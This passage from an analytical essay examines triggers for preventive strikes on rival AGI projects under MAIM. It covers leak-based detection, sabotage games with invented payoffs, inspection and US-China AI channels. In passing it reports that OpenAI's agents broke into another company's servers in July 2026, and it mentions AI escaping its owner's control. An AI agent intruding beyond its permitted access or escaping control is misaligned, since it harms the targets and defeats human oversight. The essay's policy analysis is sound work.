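MIRI replies that this is the latest a government could react. It compares the problem to nuclear breakout because a state could go very quickly from a permitted use, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a decisive weapon, so its rivals would need nearly perfect monitoring and a very fast response. Iran's breakout time fell to about 12 days, but Iran would still have needed months to make a bomb. Nobody knows whether an AI project would have a comparable final step. CNAS argues in *Superpowers and AGI* that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes be unworkable. If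 so, a rival would have some time left even after the line was crossed.

Companies automate their research gradually, so it is also unclear when that research becomes "fully" automated. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday implies that agents already supplied about three-quarters of the combined effort in August 2026.

A government would have to learn of the change early enough to act. Suppose it depends on a leak and needs one month after the leak to decide. The table shows its chance of learning in time, using the invented leak rates from the earlier discussion of secrecy.

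| Time from full automation to superintelligence | Leak chance of 20% a month | Leak chance of 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36% | 10% |
| 6 months | 67% | 23% |
| 12 months | 91% | 43% |

Hendrycks's position is strongest if the process takes a year and the project leaks badly. If the project is kept secret well, it would probably stay hidden through even a six-month process.

### Comparing the four

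| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | Harmless projects it would catch | Time it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Usually, for large sites | Many, unless states have agreed to declare their chips | Months to years |
| Compute limit | Only roughly, without access to the site | Many if the limit is low, fewer if it is high | Most of the run if the limit is low, weeks if it is high |
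| Dangerous capabilities | Rarely, before release | Most leading commercial models | Little or none |
| Automated research | Mainly through leaks | Few, if "fully automated" has a clear definition | Perhaps months, but much of that may pass unnoticed |

None of the four is by itself a good trigger for an attack. The early ones would justify force against many harmless projects, and a government might notice the late ones only afterwards.

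A more promising approach is to attach a different response to each trigger. An undeclared site might prompt a question, a very large run a request for inspection, and evidence of automated research something stronger. A government that had asked about a site two years earlier would at least know where to look when a leak came. But this wouldn't make automated research any easier to detect, so the government could still have its weakest evidence when deciding on its most drastic response.

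### What happens when the line is unclear

MIRI considers the main flaw in MAIM to be its lack of clear red lines that outsiders can monitor. If China believes the line is at automated research but the United States has privately drawn it at large undeclared sites, China could cross it without knowing. A state could just as easily cross a line knowingly because it wrongly thinks its rival would never enforce it.

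A published definition would prevent some of these mistakes, but states would still have to agree on whether a particular project met it. Sarah Kreps, in a collection with colleagues, suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, another contributor, disagrees. He thinks fierce competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress.

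In Root's (2026) game-theoretic RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the race less stable. A much simpler game with invented payoffs shows how two states can end up sabotaging each other. Suppose each gets 3 if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

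Root also finds that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI or seeing it spread to other actors, could create conditions for cooperation. In the simple game, suppose each act of sabotage lowers both states' payoffs by 2, perhaps because the victim skips safety work to catch up. A state that sabotages alone now gets 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. If the other state does sabotage, it gets -2 by holding back and -3 by retaliating, so restraint is now better in both cases. This example is not evidence about real governments, but it illustrates why it matters whether leaders see the danger as defeat by a rival or as an accident that would hurt everyone.

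### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the absolute probability of a preventive war over AGI is low. Hendrycks and colleagues take a very different view. They expect states to sabotage one another's bids for dominance, though sabotage can fall well short of war.

Four variables matter most in their analysis, as quoted by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, from the version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They fit quite neatly into the earlier formula for the value of an attack:

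- the expected shift in the balance of power, which helps determine the loss, L;
- how well the available methods of attack would work, which is s;
- what those methods would cost, which is C;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which also affects L, because the rival's success does less harm if the rival would not exploit it.

The risk of attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state can hope to catch up. Even leaders who feared the worst would need to believe that force would work and would not lead to a general war that was just as bad for them, and few plans for attacking a nuclear power could offer much assurance of that.

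Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state that had already built AGI would know how much computing power, time and post-training its own project had needed, so it could set a better-informed trigger for intervening against a rival's project. It could still be wrong, because a follower can learn from published ideas or from the leader's outputs and may need far less. MAIM mainly concerns the opposite case, in which lagging states try to stop the leader.

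Some evidence suggests that the present risk is low. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but, unlike in Silicon Valley, is not developers' guiding aim. An analyst who assumed that Chinese developers shared Silicon Valley's goals would therefore underestimate the chance that a large new Chinese data centre is for everyday AI services. China's priorities could change quickly, particularly if its leaders became convinced that the United States was about to win the race.

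### Preparing for a rival's success

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy of resilience and countermeasures that avoids having to find a trigger for attack. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and aims to keep as many options open as possible, however the race to AGI unfolds.

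A government can take such measures on much weaker evidence, because a false alarm does less harm. Suppose they cost 5 and would cut the loss from a rival's success by 40%. In the first attack example, where p was 0.4 and L was 100, they would be worth

0.4 × 40 − 5 = 11,

slightly more than an immediate attack. They would break even if the chance that the project was real was only 12.5%, compared with 30% for the attack. The comparison depends on the invented 40%. Defenders would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has seen, and better missile defences would not help much against an AI that had escaped its owner's control.

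Resilience also affects a rival's decision about whether to attack. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protecting it so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival something that makes restraint more attractive. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to blame. The offer could be transparency or shared technology.

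These approaches can conflict. The RAND analysis that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development would not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Dispersal would make an attack less tempting, but it would also make it harder for a rival to count chips, and the chip count is the one trigger that outsiders can observe fairly well. These protections might alarm the rival less if the owner told it about the extra sites.

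Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe want to make harmless projects easier to recognise. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to distinguish military from civilian AI, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join for access to government contracts and valuable markets. These markers could spare an ordinary cloud business from suspicion, but they would be less useful for a general-purpose model that a civilian company built and a government later took over.

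Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. He and Mueller evaluated MAIM together for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), so their views are not fully independent. Agreement between them should count for less than agreement between unconnected researchers.

### The CNAS report and the Chinese reply

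The CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, published on 27 August 2026, comes closest to asking the US government to choose a trigger. It recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States would intervene. The report also calls for a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. At an event the following week, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify an intervention.

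Stokes divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A strike to stop China from getting AGI first would have to come in the first or second phase, while a strike to preserve an American monopoly would come in the third. He warns that the phases could blur together. Participants in an honest exercise might therefore conclude that the United States could not identify the right moment to strike.

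Other parts of Stokes's report weaken the case for a strike. If AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, letting China get it first could do much less harm to the United States than advocates of prevention assume. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China succeeds. That could let the United States catch up afterwards, in which case a strike before China finished would not be its last chance.

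He treats bombing as a last resort and suggests, in a passage quoted by TechRadar, that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". William Hartung, an arms analyst at the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, objected that striking data centres over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless.

The Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called the talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It argued that CNAS's ideas could reach official policy because the think tank has long advised the American government and one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later worked in the White House. It also warned that no country's infrastructure is safe if one state can label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

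That last argument is the strongest, because China could apply any American trigger to American data centres, and the United States has more of them. The newspaper was less fair when it presented the report as advocating strikes. Stokes asks for a study and lists strikes among several options, and the article acknowledges that he warned of escalation. The commentary is also not a government statement, although the newspaper is state-run. It says that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", but not how China would respond to an attack or whether it has its own red line for American projects.

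### Asking before attacking

Inspection could come before force at any of the four triggers. Suppose the government in the first attack example asks to inspect the site and attacks only if the owner refuses. Assume that 95% of dangerous projects would refuse, and so would half of harmless ones, which have commercial secrets to protect. A refusal then raises the probability that the project is real from 40% to 56%. If the attack remains as likely to work and the project does not finish in the meantime, the plan is worth

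0.4 × 0.95 × (0.8 × 100 − 10) − 0.6 × 0.5 × (10 + 20) = 17.6,

compared with 10 for attacking at once. The gain comes from sparing the harmless projects that let the inspectors in.

A request for inspection also warns the owner, who may use the time to copy its checkpoints elsewhere. If that lowers the attack's chance of success to 0.6, the value of requesting an inspection first drops to 10, no better than an immediate attack. It rises again to 15.4 if only 20% of harmless owners refuse. Protecting commercial secrets during inspections therefore makes a request more valuable, because fewer harmless owners would refuse and a refusal would be stronger evidence that the run is dangerous. States would need to agree on the terms before a crisis, when an owner can still object and negotiate without looking guilty.

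A diplomatic channel is quicker to set up than an inspection system. A government could use it to identify the site that worries it, ask who is using the site, and request evidence it can check, such as power records or a visit. It could also warn the other side about an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, and if the victim had been Chinese, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt explanation would have given Beijing a reason to wait, although a state could also offer such an explanation to disguise a real attack.

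In May 2026, the leaders of the United States and China decided to open a channel for talks on AI, and the two countries have begun to follow up. On 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place, or whether either government has used the incident channel.

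Even a working channel would carry only what each side chose to disclose. A Chinese official could truthfully explain that a site served customers, and an American analyst could reasonably disbelieve it. To settle a question about a particular training run, the two governments would also need an agreed way to check the answer before the run finished.
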